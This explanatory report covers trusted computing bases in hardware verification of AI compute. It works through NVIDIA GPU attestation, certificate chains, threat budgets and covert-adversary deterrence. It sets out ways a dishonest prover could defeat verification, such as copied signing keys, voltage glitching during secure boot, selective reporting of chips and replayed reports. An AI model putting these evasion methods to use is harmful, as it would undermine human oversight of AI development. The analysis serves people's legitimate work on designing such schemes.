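# Trusted computing base and vendor trust in hardware-based verification of AI compute

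## What it means to trust a component

Compute verification means checking an organisation's claims about how much computation its AI chips performed, where the chips were located, and what kind of work they did. ("Compute" means processing power and the time spent using it.) The prover operates the hardware and makes the claims. The verifier, perhaps a regulator, an auditor or a rival government, has to decide whether to believe them. In a hardware-based scheme, the chips, or small devices attached to them, produce signed reports, so the verifier doesn't have to rely on the prover's word alone.

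A developer might claim that training a model took fewer than a set number of operations. A data-centre company might claim that its chips are still in the country it declared when it bought them. A laboratory bound by an agreement might claim that it ran only the models on a declared list. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the policy background. US Executive Order 14110, since revoked, required developers to report any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a location check would let owners of export-controlled chips show that they still have them. The third claim is closest to what the paper calls detailed workload verification, in which the verifier learns a chosen property of a model or its training data without seeing the code or the data.

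One proposal for counting operations is to put meters inside the chip that register clock cycles or some other sign of activity, along with a secret key that signs the readings. To check location, a server in a known place would send the chip a challenge, time the signed reply, and estimate the distance from the delay. In both cases the verifier receives signed data and infers the operation count or location without observing it directly. That inference relies on a meter, a key, some firmware (the low-level software that runs a device) and the company that made all of them. If any of these is faulty or corrupt, the resulting number may be worthless but look exactly like a reliable one.

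### The trusted computing base

In computer security, the set of parts that can spoil a conclusion in this way is called the trusted computing base, or TCB. The term comes from American military computing in the 1970s, when people shared machines and had to be kept from reading or altering data they had no right to. *Trusted Computing Base (TCB)* (Nibaldi, 1979), a report from the research corporation MITRE, defined it as the totality of access control mechanisms in an operating system, meaning everything that decides who may read or change what. Separating the TCB from the rest of the system was meant to reduce how much had to be proved. If the TCB contains every mechanism that affects security, it is enough to prove that the TCB is correct.

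The US Department of Defense made the trusted computing base (TCB) central to its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, a standard for grading computers usually called the Orange Book, after its cover. The National Computer Security Center's *Guidelines for Writing Trusted Facility Manuals* dates the first edition to 15 August 1983 and its adoption as a department-wide standard, with a few changes, to December 1985. The Department of Defense (1985) defines the TCB as "the totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system", hardware, firmware and software together, whose combination enforces a security policy. The department's *DoD Standard 5200.28*, a list of the changes between the two editions, shows that this wording did not change from 1983. It also shows that the 1985 edition slightly relaxed a requirement for the higher grades, so that manufacturers had to explain in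 their design documents why the TCB was "tamper resistant" rather than "tamperproof".

The Orange Book requires designers to build the TCB so that protection does not depend on trusting anything outside it. A part therefore belongs in the TCB if its misbehaviour could break the policy, even if nobody thinks of it as a security part. On a general-purpose computer, the TCB may include the entire operating system. The more code the TCB contains, the harder it is to be confident in it.

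According to the glossary, correct enforcement depends on both the TCB's mechanisms and the settings that administrators enter, such as a user's clearance. Even a perfect mechanism gives a wrong result if a setting is wrong. In compute verification, the settings include the list of acceptable firmware versions and the list of chips that the prover is supposed to own.

In one respect, the old definition is too narrow for compute verification. Nibaldi left out physical, personnel and administrative safeguards and referred readers to a Pentagon directive for those. That was reasonable when the department owned the building and worried about what users and their programs might do inside the machine. In compute verification, the prover owns the building and is also the party under suspicion. The verifier also wants a true statement about someone else's computer, whereas the Pentagon wanted to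 keep files secret on its own. The TCB here therefore means all the hardware, firmware and software that could make the scheme's conclusion false or leak protected data, either by failing or by working as a dishonest maker intended.

Under this definition, a TCB is always specific to a particular claim. *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security* states, "A trusted system must be trusted for something." For example, a broken operation meter makes the operation count unreliable but doesn't affect the location check, which relies on the key, the signing circuit and the timing server.

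### Trusted and trustworthy

In security, "trusted" is closer to a warning than to the praise it is in ordinary speech. Gollmann (2006), in *Why Trust is Bad for Security*, recalls that specialists in the 1980s used "trusted" for components "that can hurt you" and "trustworthy" for components that came with evidence that they would not. A TCB in this sense is a list of components that can cause harm, and adding a component to the list does not make it more trustworthy.

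A component can be trusted without being trustworthy, or the reverse. If the parties to a treaty rely on a meter of secret design for their whole operation count, the meter is trusted, but nobody outside the company that made it knows whether it is trustworthy. A meter that three independent laboratories have dismantled and tested, but that no scheme uses, is trustworthy but not trusted.

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), a document of the internet's main standards body, draws the distinction a little differently. It defines trust as a choice that one party makes about a system, and trustworthiness as a quality of the system that can inform that choice. This version draws attention to who is trusting, since one government may rely on a chip that another refuses to rely on, even though the silicon is identical. But the older sense of trust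 as dependence is safer for auditing a scheme, because a verifier may depend on a chip's power-management firmware without choosing to, or even having heard of it.

### One small device and the tools it uses

Suppose the verifier receives the message "I am chip 17 and I run firmware F" from a device in the prover's data centre. This message involves most of the mechanisms of hardware verification.

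The device sends a hash of F rather than F itself, which may be a large file. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, which is 64 hexadecimal characters for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single bit gives an unrelated one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same SHA-256 hash. When a device records the hash of its firmware, software or configuration for this purpose, engineers call the result a measurement. The verifier compares the measurement with a published hash, called the reference value.

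Anyone could type the message, so the device also signs it. It holds a private key, a long secret number, and there is a matching public key that anyone may have. Write H(F) for the hash of F, and n for a random number that the verifier has just sent. The device then computes

m = (chip 17, H(F), n)
s = Sign(private key, m)

and sends both m and s. The verifier runs a checking procedure on m, s and the public key, which succeeds only if s fits exactly that message. Producing a fitting s without the private key is, as far as anyone knows, infeasible. The number n is there so that the prover cannot replay a message that chip 17 signed last year, when it still ran F.

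The verifier also has to know that the public key belongs to chip 17. It relies on a certificate, which is a statement, signed with another party's key, that a given public key belongs to a given device. The signer is usually the vendor, the company that designs the chip, installs its keys and signs its firmware. The vendor's signing key may have its own certificate, signed with a higher key, and so on up a certificate chain to a key that no other key certifies. The verifier accepts that top key from the start. NVIDIA's AI chips have a certificate chain of this kind.

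The device has a similar stopping point. Some component has to compute H(F) before F runs, and nothing runs earlier that could check that component. It is called the root of trust, and is often a small program in memory that nobody can rewrite. NIST, the US standards agency, gives two definitions in its *roots of trust* glossary entry, and they fall on opposite sides of the distinction above. One describes "highly reliable" components that perform critical security functions, which means they are trustworthy. The other describes a starting point that is "implicitly trusted". Gollmann quotes a blunter definition from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, which says that roots of trust must always behave as expected because nobody can detect it when they do not. He objects that the group's glossary entry then moves straight on to the trustworthiness of the whole platform, as if relying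 on a part were a reason to rely on it.

As the device starts, a chain of measurements runs upward from the root. Birkholz and colleagues describe a machine with a start-up program in read-only memory, a bootloader and an operating system kernel. The start-up program measures the bootloader before launching it, and either signs the result or stores it where the bootloader cannot alter it. The bootloader then measures the kernel in the same way. No layer measures the start-up program, so confidence in its soundness depends on an endorsement, a statement from an outside party that in practice is likely to be the manufacturer.

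Secure boot follows the same sequence, but at each step the device checks that the next piece of firmware carries a signature from an approved key and refuses to run it otherwise. Measurement only records what ran. Unless the device also blocks old versions, secure boot will accept any version the vendor has signed, including those with known vulnerabilities, so the verifier needs the measurement to find out which one is running.

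Attestation is the resulting signed statement of the device's identity and the code it has loaded. Checking it means verifying the signature, the certificate chain, and the freshness of n, and comparing the measurement with the reference value. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish the party that checks the attestation from the party that acts on the result. If these are separate organisations, the TCB of the party that acts also includes the other's software.

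The last tool is the trusted execution environment, or TEE, a hardware-isolated area meant to protect code and data from the machine's operator. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a TEE encrypts data before storing them in memory and decrypts them only when a computation needs them, which should keep them safe even if an attacker controls the operating system. Attestation lets a remote party confirm that its code is inside a TEE before sending secrets there. The "trusted" in the name has the 1980s meaning. RAND's page also repeats one supplier's description of this hardware as "tamper-proof" against physical access. The Department of Defense removed that word from its documentation requirements in 1985.

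### What the signature leaves open

Suppose every check succeeds, meaning that the signature is valid, the certificate chain ends at the vendor's root key, n is fresh, and H(F) equals the reference value. The verifier has then learned only that something able to use chip 17's private key signed this message after n was sent, and must infer anything further.

The matching hash for F indicates that chip 17 loaded the file the vendor published, but not whether that file counts operations correctly. F may have an ordinary bug, such as a counter that silently returns to zero when it overflows. It may also have what the Orange Book's glossary calls a trap door, a hidden mechanism that lets someone get around the protections with an unobvious trigger, such as a special sequence of keystrokes. If the published file contains either flaw, the hash still matches. To find out what F does, someone has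 to read it, test it or prove things about it, and then show that the file they examined is the one whose hash is H(F). The device also measures F only when loading it, so the measurement doesn't change if an attacker takes over the running firmware an hour later.

The key is the next weak point. Signing is arithmetic on a message and a key, and it gives the same result on any device. If the prover had a copy of chip 17's private key on a laptop, the laptop could sign "I am chip 17 and I run firmware F", and no test of the signature would show that it came from the laptop. Such a copy might exist because the factory kept one when it installed the key, a firmware flaw leaked the key, or someone opened the chip and read it out.

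O'Gara and colleagues propose that the device generate its own key pair, ideally in a dedicated security module, and that outside parties receive the public key before any measurements begin. The factory then has no copy of the private key, provided that the module generates its keys as documented and the vendor certifies only keys that originated in real chips. The verifier cannot check either condition from the message.

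A copied key invalidates the location claim, because the timing server measures the distance to whatever device signs with the key, which may not be the chip. A signal travels at most about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives two milliseconds after the challenge puts the signer within about 300 kilometres of the server. A laptop in the declared country with the copied key can pass this test while chip 17 trains models on another continent.

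Even if F is sound and the key never left the chip, F can report only what its meters register. An AI chip may contain several small processors with their own firmware, and a measurement of F covers only F. The prover might also restart chip 17 under different firmware every evening and return to F before the next challenge. Each attestation the verifier sees would then be true, but none would cover what the chip did overnight. Birkholz and colleagues discuss a related difficulty using the example of a large network router, a chassis with many slots. The router's trustworthiness depends on all of its slots, so each slot has to produce its own evidence, which one main slot collects and passes on. An AI server is a similar composite device.

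A prover can leave a large share of a data centre's computation out of its reports. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second performs about 3.1 × 10^21 over ninety days, so roughly 32,000 such chips reach 10^26 operations in that time. If a prover trains on 40,000 chips for ninety days but submits reports from only 30,000, the reported total is 9.3 × 10^25, under the 10^26 limit, while the true total is about 1.2 × 10^26. Every submitted report still has a valid signature and an accurate meter reading. O'Gara and colleagues call this selective reporting. They argue that to catch it, a verifier has to establish which chips make up the cluster, which a signature from any single chip cannot do.

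## Stating the claim, the parties and the adversary

Before listing a scheme's trusted parts, the designer has to know what the scheme is supposed to show and who might want to falsify the result. The TCB depends on the adversary as well as the claim, because different adversaries can reach different parts of the scheme.

A remote hacker usually can't touch the voltage regulator that powers a server's AI chip, but the server's operator can. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe an attack on secure boot in which someone replaces the firmware and then disturbs the supply voltage as the chip checks the signature. On an unprotected chip, the check can wrongly succeed. The regulator therefore belongs in the TCB if the adversary is the operator, but can usually stay out of it if the adversary is a remote hacker, even though the machine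 and the claim are the same. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) raises a similar objection to on-chip activity counters and clocks, which are part of the silicon the operator controls.

### A true report and a kept secret

The verifier needs the report to be true, and the prover needs its model weights, training data and customers' messages to stay secret. Security engineers call these properties integrity and confidentiality, and the same machine has a different trusted set for each.

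Suppose the parties install a test machine in the prover's data centre. The prover loads a model, the machine runs the verifier's safety test on it, and the only output is "pass" or "fail". To believe the result, the verifier relies on the component that checks whether this is the model the prover deploys, and on the key that signs the answer. The prover's secrets can stay safe even if both of these fail. The prover relies on the code that restricts the output to one word, and on the shielding that keeps radio signals from carrying data out of the room. A hole in the shielding could leak the whole model without making the test result wrong. Both parties rely on the processor. The verifier needs it to compute the correct answer, and the prover needs it not to hide data in that answer.

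The division isn't exact. The verifier also has a secret to keep, because a prover that can read the test questions in advance can train the model to pass them. An honest prover also has reason to care about integrity if a faulty machine could wrongly flag it for cheating.

The two needs also differ in how many devices an attacker has to compromise. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that evading limits on AI development would take a large number of compromised chips, whereas stealing a powerful model might take only one. A few compromised devices among thousands are therefore tolerable for a verifier adding up training operations, but not for a prover whose weights are on every device.

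### Three settings

In the first case, a national regulator checks a domestic company. The company keeps the chips in its own building or rents them from a cloud provider, which may be able to report on its customer. Petrie and Aarne expect a dishonest company to involve only a few trusted employees, because any of them might talk. Such a group could buy knowledge of a firmware flaw, exploit a loosely worded rule, secretly connect two clusters declared as separate, or tamper with a few chips and report them as lost. They cite Volkswagen as a precedent, where dozens of employees were involved in modifying cars to pass emissions tests. A reasonable attack budget, meaning the people, money, time and equipment to plan for, is therefore dozens of skilled insiders with physical access to the chips but no support from an intelligence service.

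An exporting state that wants to know how a foreign data centre uses its chips has a harder task. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that verified use could replace some of the sweeping American bans on chip exports to whole countries. The foreign owner holds the chips, out of reach of the exporter's police and courts, and may collude with smugglers, customers or its own government. The vendor may side with the exporting state, which gives the owner a reason to distrust the chip as well. Petrie and Aarne's threat models don't include this case, so the adversary's budget is a matter of judgement. A company's resources are about right if the host government is indifferent, but far too low if it wants the chips for its own military. The exporter often can't tell which is true, so it is safer to assume that a state is helping the owner.

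The most demanding setting is an agreement between rival states. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts one for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Each state would hold its own chips, though inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to them. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* assumes that the prover is a government colluding with all its domestic companies to break the rules, and that the verifier is another such alliance, which wants to steal the prover's weights and code.

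For covert attacks by a state, Petrie and Aarne suggest a budget of hundreds of specialists. A state might also help design the monitoring hardware and leave a weakness in it, such as an enclosure that a particular kind of laser can defeat. Petrie and Aarne cite the Biological Weapons Convention as an example of imperfect but useful verification, and credit it with making violations harder through impromptu inspections. But the convention had no inspection regime of its own, and the Soviet Union breached it with a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, so a budget of hundreds may be too small.

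### Cheats who don't want to be caught

An affordable scheme won't stop every attack by hundreds of government specialists, but it may not have to if the attacker has a lot to lose from being discovered.

In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) developed this idea for cryptographic protocols in which parties who distrust each other jointly compute something from their private data. Earlier work mostly assumed one of two kinds of adversary. Semi-honest parties follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the messages, while malicious parties may do anything at all. Protocols designed for semi-honest parties were efficient but often too weak, and those that protected against malicious parties were usually too slow to use. Aumann and Lindell's covert adversary may also do anything, but will cheat only if it expects not to be caught. They thought such behavior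 was common in business, politics and diplomacy.

Their definition uses a number ε between 0 and 1, called the deterrence factor. If a strategy could succeed in cheating with probability p, the honest parties must catch it with probability at least ε × p. Cheating can still succeed, since the definition guarantees only a chance of catching it, but this weaker guarantee takes much less computation to provide. In one of their protocols, one party prepares several scrambled copies of a circuit and the other opens all but one to check them. With three copies ε is 1/2, and with ten it is about 9/10.

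Cankaya applies the model to AI agreements. Cheating is deterred when

chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

Suppose a prover gains 10 units of value from a secret training run and loses 100 if it is caught. The verifier then needs a detection probability above 10% to deter the run, which is much easier to achieve than making secret training impossible.

This calculation assumes that the cheater keeps the gain even when caught. That is realistic for a trained model, since nobody can undo the training and copies are easy to hide. Asharov and Orlandi, in *Calling out Cheaters*, give a more general condition. Write H for the payoff from honesty, S for the payoff from successful cheating and F for the payoff from being caught. Honesty is the better choice when

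ε > (S − H) / (S − F)

Here H = 0 and S = 10. If the cheater keeps the gain, F = 10 − 100 = −90, and the threshold is 10/100, or 10%. If the verifier can take the gain away, F = −100 and the threshold falls to 10/110, about 9%.

Whether a cheater keeps the gain after being caught matters more when the gain is large. If the training run is worth 200, a detection probability above 67% deters a cheater who would lose the gain, but one who would keep it comes out ahead even if detection is certain. Aumann and Lindell make the same point about bank robbers, who would be harder to deter if they could keep the money after their arrest. A state that expects advanced AI to give it lasting military dominance may be able to keep its gain after being caught, in which case better monitoring alone won't deter it.

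The required probability of detection also has to hold for the easiest way of cheating. Baker and colleagues argue that a scheme is about as strong as its weakest part, because a rational cheater will look for it. If a verifier would catch tampering 90% of the time but a hidden data centre only 5% of the time, the inequality should use 5%. A state can also rehearse its attack in secret on a copy of the monitoring equipment, as Cankaya notes, and use it only once it works reliably. The inequality should therefore use the chance of catching a practised attack.

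Random inspection is much more likely to catch large schemes than small ones. Aarne and Petrie consider inspectors who examine one finished device in every thousand. If an attacker has slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the inspectors will pick at least one with probability 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. By the same formula, the chance of detection is 10% for 106 compromised devices and 0.1% for a single device, even if the examination never misses a compromised device. To deter someone who needs only one device, the penalty would have to exceed 1,000 times the gain. A sampling rate that protects the operation count may therefore do almost nothing to protect the model weights.

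A larger penalty for getting caught also strengthens deterrence. Asharov and Orlandi observe that in the basic covert model, only the victim learns about the cheating, and outsiders can't tell a true accusation from a false one. They add a certificate of cheating that anyone can check, which reveals none of the victim's secrets and can't be forged to frame an innocent party. If public exposure raised the penalty in the example from 100 to 1,000, a detection probability just above 1% would be enough to deter cheating.

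### Malfunction or cheating

A hash mismatch in the prover's records may be caused by deliberate evasion, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory, or an error by the checking software in an unusual case. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. A cheater who can pass off an anomaly as a malfunction has less to fear from detection. If the verifier notices 20% of attempts but can show bad faith in only a third of those, the effective detection probability is below 7%, and cheating is again worthwhile in the example with a gain of 10 and a loss of 100.

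An adversary running a large AI cluster could blame signs of cheating on hardware faults or numerical noise. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 chips, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware problems. Even healthy chips can give slightly different answers to the same calculation because of rounding in parallel arithmetic. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) treats this noise as a source of plausible deniability, which a verifier can remove by reproducing the calculation bit for bit.

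A party that is about to be caught might stop responding and blame a crash, but good records can also remove this excuse. Aumann and Lindell reply that honest parties can save their inputs, random numbers and incoming messages to disk as they go, and resume after a crash. A crash that happened at the critical moment and also destroyed the disk would then look very suspicious. Similarly, in Cankaya's design, the verifier receives hashes of the prover's network traffic as it occurs, and each hash commits the prover to data that the verifier may demand later. If the prover can't produce data that match a chosen hash, it fails the check outright. If the data match but rerunning the computation gives a different result, the parties investigate.

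Some unexplained faults will remain, and Cankaya proposes that the parties agree in advance how many to tolerate. This fault budget is partly meant to protect the prover, because a verifier's device could leak one secret bit each time it failed on purpose. It can also limit how many mismatches the prover can blame on random faults. Suppose honest equipment averages 20 random mismatches a month in tests, and the parties set the limit at 34. An honest prover would exceed it about once in fifty years. A dishonest prover that knew its true number of faults could still add 14 fake ones in an average month, so the verifier has to work out how much computation those 14 could conceal.

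Above the limit, Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier escalate gradually. It could ask for clarification, then investigate a specific question, demand more intrusive checks in that area, call for a temporary pause of the cluster, or impose partial penalties. To decide whom to blame, they suggest requiring cloud providers and governments to report violations they could be expected to notice, so that silence would be evidence of complicity. Cankaya wants any such procedure to end reliably in a finding of error or malice, but leaves open what procedure both sides would accept. It would have to avoid both treating every bug as a violation, which would soon destroy an agreement, and accepting every excuse, which would make the agreement useless.

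### Checking the past and limiting the future

Verification establishes what the prover has done. Some proposals add enforcement, in which the hardware restricts what the prover can do next. A chip might refuse to train a model above a certain size, or stop working without a current licence signed by a government. Aarne and Petrie suggest such licences for chips that "go missing" in a foreign country, since the licensing authority could refuse to renew the licences. Both kinds of control are possible with the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), a design that seals an AI chip in an enclosure with a guarantee processor. This small, auditable processor observes the chip and signs claims about its use. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the power to set the rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states.

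For verification, it is usually enough to plan for a covert adversary, because if a state expels the inspectors and announces that it is leaving the agreement, the verifier no longer needs a signed report to know that something is wrong. Enforcement, however, is supposed to keep working even then. The state has already accepted the consequences of being caught, so they can't deter it from attacking repeatedly.

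Petrie and Aarne therefore assume a much larger attack budget for enforcement. A state in open breach might assign thousands of experts to find a flaw it could exploit across all its chips, or set up a production line to disable the controls one chip at a time. They consider it sufficient for verification if the enclosure shows signs of tampering, but for enforcement it also has to disable the chip permanently before an attacker can bypass the controls or extract the keys.

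Cutting the power to a whole data centre looks like a simpler form of enforcement, but in an open breach by a state, it depends on who physically controls the site. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) treats complete shutdown as a reliable last resort once all chips are in monitored facilities, because the operator can switch them off from a single point. In such a breach, however, the operator is on the side of the state, which wants the chips to keep running.

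Enforcement adds parts to the prover's trusted set as well. Under verification alone, a prover can refuse a demand for evidence and accept the consequences, but if its chips need a licence, whoever controls the licensing key can switch them off. Petrie and Aarne also warn of hidden sabotage, such as subtle errors that slow a rival's research, and compare it to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. The prover therefore has to trust that the licensing system and the shutdown circuit will not be used against it, even if neither can leak data.

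Hardware that enforces an agreement's limits makes a sudden exit harder, but Aarne and Petrie think that verification alone would probably be more stable between two rivals. If one side detects that the other has broken a verification agreement, it can respond at once because its own chips are unrestricted. But if one side secretly gets around enforced limits, the other may remain locked in while it looks for a way to free its own chips. Aarne and Petrie make an exception for cases where even a short breach could bring catastrophe or a decisive advantage before anyone could respond. They did not consider such cases particularly plausible in 2025.

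## Listing what a GPU attestation depends on

Once the claim and the adversary are settled, the designer can list the parts an attestation depends on by following one from the chip to the verifier's acceptance, asking at each step what would happen if that part were faulty or malicious. The chip here is an NVIDIA data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that does most AI computation) in what NVIDIA calls confidential computing mode. In this mode, the GPU and a protected area of the server's ordinary processor (CPU) together form a TEE.

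### From the key to the signed report

The chain starts with a private signing key. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes it as fused into the GPU during manufacture, by permanently setting one-time switches in the silicon, and never exposed to software, firmware or the host machine. It is unclear from this description whether the chip generated the key itself, as O'Gara and colleagues recommend, or whether a factory machine wrote it in and could have kept a copy. Someone with a copy, whether taken from the factory or extracted by opening the chip, could sign attestations for that GPU from somewhere else.

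Even a key that never leaves the chip can sign a false statement, because some firmware has to control what the key signs, even though it can't read the key. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*, a contributor explains that the GPU splits this work between two partitions on a small processor called the GSP. One partition reads requests and composes replies, and the other signs them. The first is more exposed because it handles messages from outside. If an attacker takes it over and then breaks into the signing partition, the genuine key may sign a false measurement, and the verifier has no way to tell.

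Before any of this firmware runs, two components check the firmware of the FSP, another small processor on the GPU, according to the same contributor. One is the FSP's own boot ROM, code built into the silicon. The other is the external root of trust, a separate chip on the circuit board that starts earlier and controls updates to the flash memory where the firmware is stored. An attacker presumably has to get past both to start unsigned firmware. NVIDIA can't patch a mistake in a boot ROM once the chip is made.

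NVIDIA gives more detail on how start-up turns into evidence for its BlueField-3, a processor that handles a server's network traffic. In NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the factory stores a device certificate in write-protected memory, and at every boot the device generates two more below it. One contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first changeable firmware, and the other a hash of the firmware that runs afterwards. The last key in the chain signs the measurements. BlueField-3 follows an industry standard called DICE, in which each layer typically derives a secret for the next:

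next secret = KDF(current secret, H(next firmware))

KDF is a one-way function for making keys. If anyone changes a single bit of the next firmware, that firmware receives a different secret and therefore different keys, which don't match the earlier certificates. But the lowest layer has access to its own secret and computes the hash. If that layer is compromised, it can put the hash of good firmware into the formula and then start different firmware.

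Old firmware with a valid NVIDIA signature is another risk, since its flaws are often public. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* says that once a server with eight Hopper GPUs (the generation before Blackwell) has used Secure AI with firmware 1.8.0 or later, NVIDIA does not support rolling it back to 1.7.1 or earlier. That could mean the hardware blocks the rollback, or only that NVIDIA won't help if something goes wrong. The verifier should therefore check the firmware version in each report.

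The GPU gets its work from a driver, which is NVIDIA software running on the CPU. On Intel and AMD servers, the driver runs inside a confidential virtual machine (Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP), whose memory the CPU is supposed to hide from the machine's operator. The driver connects to the GPU using SPDM, a standard protocol that components use to identify themselves and report measurements, and the two then encrypt the data they exchange. If the CPU's protection fails, the operator may be able to read the session keys and the data, or replace the driver, while the GPU continues to issue genuine reports. The verifier therefore relies on Intel's or AMD's keys, firmware and certificates as well as NVIDIA's.

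Valid reports from a CPU and a GPU don't prove that the two chips are in the same server. A prover could pair a sound CPU in one machine with a sound GPU in another and do its real work on a third. To rule this out, the software inside the virtual machine has to fetch the GPU's report over its own encrypted session, and the CPU's report has to show that this software fetched it.

### Where the "yes" comes from

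NVIDIA offers a Remote Attestation Service that checks attestations by comparing the GPU's report and the CPU's measurements with a manifest of reference values. *NVIDIA Attestation* (2026) lists two supporting services, one that supplies the manifests and one that reports whether NVIDIA has revoked a certificate.

If a manifest lists flawed firmware as good, every verifier that uses the manifest will accept that firmware. If it leaves out a good version, honest provers running that version will fail the check, and a dishonest prover can then blame a real mismatch on a similar omission. When the certificate service doesn't respond, the verifier has to either reject honest chips or risk accepting a revoked one. A prover may be able to cause such an outage if the query passes through its network.

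A verifier can remove NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service from its TCB by running the checks on its own computers, but it still needs NVIDIA's manifests and root certificate. Using third-party software doesn't necessarily remove the service. Confident Security's *Open-Sourcing go-nvtrust a Go Library for NVIDIA GPU and NVSwitch Confidential Computing* announces an open-source library that collects the evidence and sends it to NVIDIA's service for a verdict.

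### Six signers in one switch tray

A GPU is only part of an AI server. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, for example, is a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs and 36 Grace CPUs. The GPUs exchange data over fast connections called NVLink, which run through switch trays that are themselves small computers. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists everything in a tray that can sign a report.

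The tray has a management controller for remote administration, an FPGA (a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured by loading a file), a CPU and two NVSwitch chips. Each of these five components has its own external root of trust, which measures the component's firmware or, for the FPGA, its configuration file. Each root also reports on its own firmware, so a corrupted root could report the hash of uncorrupted firmware for itself.

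The sixth signer is a TPM (Trusted Platform Module), a standard security chip that keeps a record of how the CPU started. It stores measurements in registers that software can add to but can't overwrite before the next restart:

new value = H(old value, measurement)

According to NVIDIA's current manual, the TPM covers the bootloaders of the tray's operating system and some of the start-up settings. The previous version was more specific and limited attestation to two registers, which hold measurements of the core start-up firmware, drivers and security configuration. Neither description covers the programs that the operating system runs later, so an attacker who changes one after start-up does not alter the TPM's record.

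Separate roots help isolate faults, so a bug in the FPGA's root, for example, doesn't falsify the report on an NVSwitch. But they also give the verifier more reports to check. A GB200 NVL72 rack has nine switch trays, so a complete check of the switches alone takes 45 reports from external roots and nine from TPMs.

Each tray's management controller gathers the reports from that tray's five external roots, and an outside verifier who uses this route communicates only with the controller. The controller can't forge a report because it doesn't have the roots' keys, but it can withhold one, or forward the request to a tray in another building and return a genuine report from there. To catch this, the verifier needs a list of which certificate belongs in which tray.

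A dishonest controller could also replay an old report if the verifier doesn't insist on its own random number. On one of NVIDIA's two routes, this number is optional. If the verifier leaves it out, the controller generates one, and the signature then doesn't show that the report is new. Both routes also require a login, which the prover, as the tray's owner, can refuse to provide. The TPM's record comes through the tray's operating system rather than the controller, and that operating system is part of what the verifier is trying to check.

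The certificates for the TPM's signing key form a four-level chain (NVIDIA, 2026). NVIDIA's root key certifies an intermediate key at the company's headquarters, which certifies keys at the provisioning facilities. A facility's key then certifies the signing key in each tray. Anyone who stole a facility key could certify a signing key that exists only on a laptop, and so could NVIDIA itself. If NVIDIA discovered the theft and revoked the facility key, legitimate trays certified with that key would also fail the check. NVIDIA's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* lists several facility-level certificates for switch trays in the newer Vera Rubin racks. Using several should limit how many trays a single revocation affects, but each additional key must also be protected from theft.

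The TPM's manufacturer certifies another key, the endorsement key, which can decrypt but not sign. To check that a signing key is inside a TPM, someone can encrypt a secret for the endorsement key in a form that the TPM will release only if it also holds the signing key. If the secret comes back, both keys are in the same chip. This test relies on the manufacturer certifying only endorsement keys that are in real TPMs. If the manufacturer certified a software imitation, NVIDIA's provisioning facility would accept it, and the verifier would later see a valid NVIDIA certificate.

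All the external roots have certificates that lead back to NVIDIA. NVIDIA does not support attestation certificates from anyone else for them, so the five roots are not independent, and a verifier who distrusts NVIDIA gains little from having five. BlueField-3 is more flexible because customers can add their own certificate chains alongside NVIDIA's. A government could use this to record that it had inspected a particular device, but the same NVIDIA hardware would still compute the hashes and hold the keys.

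### Coverage in late 2026

GPU confidential computing is no longer limited to a single GPU, although papers from 2025 often describe it that way. The description was broadly accurate for the first releases. NVIDIA made the single-GPU version generally available with CUDA 12.4, then announced in *Announcing NVIDIA Secure AI General Availability* that it had extended protection to servers with eight Hopper GPUs and four switches, all assigned to one confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA removed encryption from the NVLink connections to make these servers faster. Attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs. A prover that uses this mode to protect its weights relies on nobody being able to tap the connections inside the server.

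Blackwell took longer to support multiple GPUs. NVIDIA's release notes of August 2025 still listed only single-GPU operation for the B200 (NVIDIA, 2025). By July 2026, B200 and B300 servers could protect up to eight GPUs with encrypted NVLink. NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal performance with this protection on. In its own tests of the language model Qwen 3.5 on a B300 server, throughput fell by 1% to 7.5%, depending on the number of simultaneous requests and the length of the text. A 7.5% loss would be noticeable for a prover with thousands of GPUs.

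Attestation of a whole rack also depends on the CPU. NVIDIA's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform* (January 2026) lists confidential computing as "NA" for the Grace CPU and "Supported" for its successor, Vera, and calls the Rubin platform the first rack-scale TEE. NVIDIA's current product page, *Confidential AI Solutions*, describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 as a single security domain covering 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections between them. Because NVIDIA supplies both the CPU's and the GPU's protection on this rack, the verifier depends on fewer companies but relies more heavily on NVIDIA.

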